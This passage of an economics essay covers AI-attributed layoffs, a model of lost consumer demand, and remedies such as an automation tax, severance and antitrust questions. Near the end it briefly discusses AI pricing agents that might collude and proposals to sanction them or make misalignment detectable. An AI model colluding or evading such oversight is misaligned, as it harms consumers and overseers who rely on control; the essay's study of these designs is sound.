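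Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed staff find new jobs, keeps a similar count. By the end of November, employers had blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, including 142,393 in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026). Without November, Challenger's total is about 193,000, so the two counts don't cover quite the same announcements.

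Neither count includes a company that quietly stops hiring or lets its staff shrink as people leave. But Challenger records planned cuts, some of which take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month, with a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, points out that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

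Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier. The fall is only partly reassuring, because Blumenfeld's figures imply that more than half of it came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%. Cuts at technology companies rose by 16%.

AI layoffs are still a tiny part of the labour market. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of everyone on their payrolls, while announced AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. All the AI cuts Challenger has counted since 2023 total about 0.13% of US jobs. Suppose the workers who lost those jobs earned average wages, recovered only 30% of their pay and had been spending half their income in the affected industries, as in the first numerical example of the layoff model. The lost sales would then be less than 0.05% of the country's wage bill, far too small to detect in national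 statistics.

### Unemployment and data centres

Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4% that month, but employers shed 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Most workers are keeping their jobs, but job seekers are finding fewer openings. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Because that estimate comes from a statistical model, it can include people whom firms never hired, but it also depends on the model's assumptions.

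Building data centres has created work. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction most exposed to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. We can't subtract the 208,000 layoffs from this figure to find AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements rather than an estimate against a trend, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

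The construction boom still matters to the layoff model because the electricians it employs spend their wages. Annual investment in AI hardware in the US is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Some of that money goes abroad, but the increase is much larger than the wages lost to announced AI layoffs, which supports Patel's objection that investment would keep the economy from shrinking. This doesn't show what will happen when companies build fewer data centres.

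The layoff model also depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. Five weeks' pay is about a tenth of a year's wages, much less than the 70% loss in the numerical examples, though a worse-paid job afterwards would add to the loss for years.

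### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no such gap. The losses are concentrated where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, and they come mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

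Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as early descriptive findings, not as proof that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Summer is a good time to look because new graduates are searching for work and their unemployment is usually highest. They compared that summer with the previous four, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

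Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a shop isn't unemployed, though there is one fewer young programmer. The harm in that case would be lower pay and a worse start to a career. The 19% also doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers have lost their jobs, because it compares two groups and can grow if the less exposed occupations hire more young people.

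In the layoff model, a firm that gives a task to AI instead of hiring someone reduces spending much as a layoff does. But the decision not to hire usually leaves less evidence of motive, because companies rarely announce it, let alone explain it.

### Why Goldman still expects a wave

In its 2027 outlook, published in mid-November 2026, Goldman wrote that the layoff rate had stayed historically low despite fears at the start of the year of a wave of AI layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, explains why the bank still expects one. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that automation displaces few people while the economy is healthy and many more during slowdowns. Routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, fell as a share of US employment in several recessions between the early 1980s and 2020, and that share never recovered. Briggs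 estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. Since Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, it expects the larger effects to come later.

A forecast about the next recession is hard to prove wrong until that recession comes. It would look much weaker if jobs exposed to AI fell no faster than others during it.

In the basic layoff model, firms have no reason to wait for a recession, since their savings don't depend on sales. Goldman's pattern fits Banerjee and Wang's model better, in which firms give up their specialist teams when sales fall. But the pattern has other possible explanations. For example, managers may find it easier to justify cuts they already wanted when everyone expects bad news. If AI layoffs do coincide with a recession, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the fall in sales the layoffs caused.

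Some writers doubt that a wave of layoffs is coming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects people to spend more of their time checking and supervising work as AI does more of it. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons why a middle manager might keep staff whom AI could replace, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame if things go wrong. If Hanania is right, office politics may be preventing some of the layoffs that the firms in the layoff model can't agree to limit. Managers would probably find these reasons less persuasive when sales are falling.

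AI layoffs have not caused a general slump so far. But it is too early to rule out large harm later, because only about a quarter of US workplaces use AI, by the Census Bureau's count.

### What Jack Dorsey foresaw

In February 2026, the payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced it was cutting more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more with the AI tools Block was building. He also predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion" and make similar changes, according to Payments Dive.

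Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as evidence that firms can see where they are heading. It is certainly evidence that Dorsey expected other companies to make similar cuts, but he was predicting their staffing decisions, not their sales. To foresee the harm in the layoff model, he would also have had to expect the cuts to reduce spending. His prediction doesn't show that he expected this, which is the more important belief for anyone who thinks foresight creates responsibility.

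The prediction also looks poor so far, though the year he gave doesn't end until February 2027. If most companies had made cuts close to the size of Block's, the national layoff rate would have risen sharply. A confident forecast can be evidence of what an executive believed, but it doesn't show that the executive knew what would happen.

Dorsey had reasons to present the cuts as part of a general change. A company looks better run if it is early to a change everyone will make than if it hired too many people. Fortune (2026) reported that Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

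Block may have had other motives too. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported plans for a much smaller cut. None of this shows that AI was a pretext. Block had invested heavily in AI and had built its own tool, Goose. It probably had several motives for the layoffs, and from outside we can't tell how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

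### When companies blame AI

Other people think companies often use AI as an excuse. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), the media scholar Kate Fortmueller says AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for chief executives who want to cut jobs for their shareholders' benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that until December 2025 AI couldn't do any of the jobs firms were cutting.

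Roughly a third of the people in Challenger's total lost their jobs before 2026. If Andreessen is right, AI couldn't yet do their work. But some of their employers may have made the cuts because they expected that it soon would, and in that case AI was still a real reason for the cuts.

Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for certain roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the roles themselves. A company that dismisses a clerk to buy computer chips can truthfully say the layoff was "because of AI", though no program has taken over the clerk's work.

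In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced AI job cuts more often. Some began cutting jobs before they invested, to free up money. Yet the study found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. The headline's 90% comes from a separate Atlanta Federal Reserve study, in which about that share of executives said AI had not yet made their companies more productive.

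These findings fit badly with the claim that AI has taken over the work of dismissed staff, because the remaining staff should then be producing more per person. Ma's explanation is that layoffs make the remaining employees afraid of AI, and that their hostility cancels out the productivity gains. Ma's team analysed millions of employee reviews and found that firms whose staff felt better about AI were more productive. But a firm in trouble may have both unhappy staff and low productivity, whatever it does with AI. The rise in both kinds of announcement is also weak evidence that one leads to the other, since the spread of AI alone could have made both more common.

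Investors didn't usually reward the cuts. Ma found that the average change in share price after AI layoff announcements was close to zero, so Block was unusual. Managers may still have wanted to please investors, because they may have expected share prices to rise.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The newsletter essay *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* says that executives mention AI in layoff announcements to look efficient to Wall Street and to push their remaining employees to use it. Executives also have personal reasons. In a survey of 604 chief executives that the essay cites, half believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right in 2026.

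Firms may also understate AI's role in layoffs, blaming the economy because they fear protests or bad publicity. Interview Query's *NBER*, a summary of a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that 44% of finance chiefs confirmed in private surveys that they had staffing plans related to AI. Far fewer companies have publicly announced AI layoffs.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count records the reasons employers give for job cuts and doesn't independently measure what drove each one. The count therefore can't settle why jobs disappeared.

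Surveys of companies' aims have a related weakness, which is that the aims they list can overlap. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, writing for S&P Global, report that 64% of companies use AI to make processes more efficient and 59% to make employees more productive, while only 24% name reducing headcount as an aim. They describe job cuts as a secondary consequence of AI investment, which fits the view that firms foresee layoffs without aiming at them. But a company can make a process more efficient by running it with fewer people, so the aim of efficiency may include reducing headcount.

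Documents written before the announcement would be better evidence. If a company had listed the tasks that AI would take over, tested the software on them and cut the matching jobs, its explanation would be fairly convincing. If it cut the same share of every department and later rehired for the same work, AI was probably not the main reason. Neither kind of evidence would show that the company wanted, or even expected, its rivals' sales to fall.

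### Measuring the demand externality

The sales lost to layoffs don't depend on the employer's motive. A clerk who loses a job spends less whether the employer bought software, wanted to please investors or had hired too many people. To measure the demand externality, researchers therefore need to track spending more than company announcements.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Besides customer support, they suggest studying software services and the back offices of competing banks, where regulators already require detailed reports. The banks would provide good data on automation and revenue, but a dismissed bank clerk spends little on banking. Shops, restaurants and landlords would therefore lose most of the clerk's spending, and the banks' profits could rise.

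Local data would suit the problem better. Suppose employers in a town with 20,000 workers replaced 400 office staff with AI. If those staff had earned average wages, recovered 30% of their pay and spent half their income in the town both before and after, local businesses would lose sales worth 0.7% of the town's wages. Researchers might detect a loss of that size by combining payroll records with card payments, especially if they had data from many towns. The most useful figures would be the sales of local businesses that kept all their staff, since the model predicts that they lose customers too.

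A link between layoffs and falling sales wouldn't be enough to show that layoffs reduce sales, because businesses also lay people off after sales fall. Researchers could look at branches of national companies whose head offices automated the same job everywhere at once, since the state of one town's shops would have had little influence on that decision.

They would then have to check whether the externality affects firms' choices. The model predicts that an employer with a large share of local sales will automate less than a similar employer with a small share, because it bears more of the loss itself. If the two automated equally, that would count against the model's account of how firms decide, though the layoffs could still hurt other businesses.

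Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did not measure how much one firm's layoffs reduce another firm's sales, and left that to future work. The research on young workers measures jobs and pay, and Ma's study compares announcements with share prices and productivity, so neither provides that measurement.

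## What each view implies for law, taxes and AI design

People's views about who, if anyone, intends the harm tend to decide which remedy they pursue. Those who hold managers responsible for what they foresaw favor penalties, while those who think the slump is nobody's goal favor rules that work whatever managers were thinking, such as a tax on the demand externality. Nobody has yet measured that externality, which is a serious problem for taxing it but hardly matters for punishing an executive who ignored it.

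### Penalties that depend on a state of mind

A penalty for causing a slump on purpose would deter only a predatory firm that automates to ruin its rivals, not firms that just want to save on wages. Extending the penalty to firms that knew about the harm would affect more companies, but it would also give boards a reason not to commission forecasts. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors then have to prove that a board chose not to find out about the harm.

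People who think firms have intentions of their own would penalise the company as well as its managers. This helps when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. But if the penalty still requires a harmful purpose, it won't apply to firms that only meant to cut costs.

Blame works better against conduct that one person can stop, such as lobbying against a rule that would restrain every firm. Public anger could also discourage layoffs by driving away a firm's customers. But customers rarely know how much work a firm has automated, and the firm chooses which reason to give for its layoffs.

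### Liability without intent

Two kinds of legal liability don't require intent. Under *negligence*, people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Under *strict liability*, they pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, as American courts often require of companies that use explosives.

In the milder version of the layoff model, where AI does a task for 30% of the wage, each task a firm automates costs its nine rivals sales worth 31.5% of a wage in total. If every firm had to pay its rivals that amount for each task it automated, it would automate 35% of its tasks instead of 66.5%, which is the best rate for the ten firms together. Each firm would receive as much as it paid, but the rule would still reduce automation because a firm's own choice affects only what it pays, not what it receives.

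A negligence rule could produce the same result if a court decided that automating more than 35% was careless. But the court would need to know how hard the work was to automate as well as how much harm layoffs caused.

Existing law gives little help to businesses that lose customers when another firm replaces its workers with AI. If an insurer dismisses its clerks, the restaurant next door usually can't sue for its lost lunch trade, because courts rarely compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. If they did, an employer that laid off staff might owe small sums to every business where those workers used to shop.

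Severance pay is more practical, and many countries already require it even when the employer did nothing wrong. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that severance reduces automation and replaces some lost spending. They also find that, unless it replaces all the lost income, firms still automate more than owners paying severance would jointly choose. Those owners would choose less automation than they would without severance.

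If the target is the original 35%, mandatory severance of about a third of a wage per task would reach it. Workers' average loss would fall from 0.47 of a wage per task to 0.13, and owners' gain would fall from 0.012 to 0.003. Severance is therefore a good policy for protecting workers' income but a poor one for protecting profit.

### Six instruments and one decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policy instruments by asking whether each changes a firm's decision to automate one more task. The table applies their formulas to the milder version of the model:

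| Instrument | Average automation rate | Best rate for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on capital income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 65.5% | 35% |
| Agreement among five of the ten firms | 59.5% | 35% |
| Automation tax of 0.315 of a wage per task | 35% | 35% |

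Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. Firms automate slightly more because each layoff loses them fewer sales, but the amount that would be best for them jointly rises much more.

A *universal basic income* goes to everyone, with or without a job. A clerk who loses a $4,000 monthly wage is still $4,000 a month worse off than before the layoff, so the firm's decision doesn't change. Benefits paid only to people who lose their jobs do replace part of the lost wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a basic income could widen the gap by raising profits and attracting more firms, each of which would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales it causes. They still see it as a useful addition to an automation tax because it protects people's living standards.

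A tax on capital income takes the same share of profit however much a firm automates, so a firm that keeps 70 cents of every dollar of profit still keeps the most money by automating 66.5% of its tasks.

Giving workers a share of profits makes layoffs slightly more costly to each firm. When sales fall, profits fall too, so workers receive smaller payments and buy less. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 63.6% of their tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily to increase its sales, because each dollar it paid out would bring back only five cents.

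Private bargaining fails both between a firm and its workers and among firms. Workers can demand severance, but they have no reason to bargain over the sales their firm's rivals lose. The firms do have a reason to bargain over those sales, but they can't easily keep an agreement.

The automation tax works because it charges a firm for exactly the part of the loss it would otherwise ignore. It changes the firm's decision in the same way as strict liability would, without requiring thousands of lawsuits.

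Taxes, severance and unemployment benefits have the same economic effects whichever view of intent is right. Even someone who thinks the market's purpose is to keep costs low should expect a tax to work, because it changes which production method is cheapest.

Owners' support for the tax would depend on where the money went. If the government returned it to the firms in equal shares, each would gain 0.061 of a wage per task compared with having no AI. If the government kept the money and spent none of it in the sector, each firm would lose 0.049, a worse result than under unrestrained competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on displaced workers, partly because successful retraining would reduce the tax needed later.

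### Measuring automation

Few firms could say what share of their tasks they have automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could estimate it from payroll records, AI purchases and audits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the "pay" of an AI worker is hard to measure. It considers taxing companies' use of AI instead, but warns that a tax only on outside AI services could encourage companies to build their own. Most companies that use AI merely as a tool probably wouldn't build their own, because doing so is expensive.

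A tax on AI use would also apply both to a program that replaces a clerk and to one that helps a clerk do better work. A tax on layoffs would roughly separate the two cases, but it wouldn't apply to companies that stop hiring, which seems to be the main way young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists four taxes that would fall on employers who automate: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Equal taxation is the easiest to defend without relying on the layoff model, because US employers who replace people with software save a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages. Removing this advantage would supply about a quarter of the correction needed in the milder example.

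Several bills in Congress would tax AI or help displaced workers, but they don't charge employers for each task they automate:

- A bill described by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would tax the units of text that AI processes and pay for work such as building houses and caring for children.
- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*.
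- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports.

The first bill would raise the price of AI, which would give employers some reason to automate less. Kelly's bill would raise the price only if technology companies passed the tax on to customers. Wyden's bill would replace lost income without discouraging automation.

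### Other objections to the tax

Companies might avoid an automation tax by moving work abroad. The layoff model doesn't include foreign competitors, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate their taxes or put a charge on imports, as some carbon policies do. The European Union's carbon charge on imports applies to goods such as steel and cement. A charge on the services of a foreign call centre would be harder to apply, because customs officers can't inspect how much of the work AI does.

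A tax could also discourage useful technology. Suppose the government sets the tax at 0.315 because it believes that laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay, when they actually recover 90%. Firms would then maximize their joint profit by automating 65%, and without the tax they would come close to that, at 69.5%. The tax would lower their rate to 38%, and the shortfall from maximum joint profit would be 36 times as large as without the tax.

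But if the government is right about re-employment, even half the correct tax would restore three quarters of the lost joint profit, as long as firms got the money back. A government that is unsure how well displaced workers recover should therefore start with a low tax and raise it only if the evidence supports an increase.

More capable AI makes it harder to choose the tax rate. If AI produced 10% more per task than people do, and each task brought in sales worth 1.5 times the wage, the tax in the milder example would have to rise from 0.315 to about 0.43 of a wage to keep automation at 35%. Such a tax could hold back AI that would benefit consumers, because the profit target leaves out what they gain from lower prices.

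### Why the firms can't just agree

Suppose nine of the ten firms agree to maximise their combined profit and the tenth refuses to join. In the milder example, the nine each automate 38.5% of their tasks and gain about 0.05 of a wage per task. The tenth automates 66.5% and gains about 0.10. It would gain only 0.06 by joining, and every member can see that it does better outside.

Such an agreement might also be illegal, because competitors would be limiting how they produce in order to raise their profits. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 raises a similar question about slowing AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly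 supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. As evidence that coordination began early, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure is also a reason a company might not slow down alone. The staff called on the government to act, and US antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed themselves to each other, which public support for a rival's essay doesn't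 prove.

### Should competition law make an exception?

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies needn't wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption through Congress. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out newcomers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

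The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to slow down together. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected safety.

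Companies have little official guidance on how antitrust law treats cooperation between competitors. CEI, a free-market research group, notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject without replacing them. The agencies are now working on new ones. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

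Such guidance probably wouldn't help the ten firms, because testing a product together is easier to defend than agreeing to limit automation, especially when the stated aim is higher profit. A law that limited automation at all ten firms would avoid this problem, because the firms wouldn't need an agreement.

A contract with a union that represented workers at all ten firms could also work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject bargaining with workers because one firm's staff have no stake in its rivals' sales, but a union covering the whole sector would have members with a stake in each firm's sales. It could enforce the contract by striking or suing, and US courts generally shield such contracts from antitrust law. Dockworkers on the US East Coast have used contracts with a group of port employers to keep out fully automated terminals. But a union might protect its members' jobs even where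 automation would benefit nearly everyone else.

### Changing AI agents or their incentives

People who blame the AI system might try to train it differently. A staffing program could, for example, count the sales that other firms lose because of layoffs. But a firm that wanted the highest profit would choose a program that ignored those losses, unless the law required all firms to use one that counted them.

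Pierucci and colleagues propose changing the conditions under which AI agents act. Their *governance graph* formally describes who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties and how people review the evidence. Rewards and sanctions would make following the rules each agent's best choice. This could work on pricing agents even if no one settles whether they intend to collude, as long as the agents take the sanctions into account.

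Pierucci and colleagues have applied governance graphs to collusion, but preventing collusion doesn't prevent excessive automation, which gets worse with more competition. A governance graph for agents that make staffing decisions would need to charge each firm for the sales that other firms lose because of its automation. This charge would be an automation tax that software helped to collect, and it would have to affect the profit that the agents pursue.

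Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies economic ideas inside a single AI system. Chai compares today's training methods to a city that has police but no property rights, where officials must correct every bad act. Chai proposes dividing the system into modules that compete for computing resources and lose them if they perform badly. People would still decide which modules exist, set the rules of competition and monitor the results. Chai expects this to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable", but not to eliminate it.

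One difficulty with this proposal is that competition doesn't punish a firm for losses that fall mostly on its rivals. The ten firms harm each other even though they have clear property rights and compete for customers. Modules could do the same unless the designers penalized each one for all the harm it causes. The designers would then need to know how large that harm is, just as a government needs to know the size of an externality to set a tax.

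### Reforming institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society's institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They treat alignment as one of many defences against AI's risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

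They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and with people who want to protect existing arrangements from change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient instead of treating the delay as decisive.

The same approach to layoffs would mean asking why displaced workers take so long to find good jobs. Training courses may be slow to add new skills, for example, or licensing rules may keep people out of jobs they could do well. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people time to adapt, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A temporary automation tax that paid to get people back into work faster would fit their position better than a permanent limit on AI.

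Their article sets out a research programme, so it can't show which reforms would work. But the layoff model gives reforms a measurable aim, which is to help displaced workers recover their former pay quickly enough that no automation tax is needed.
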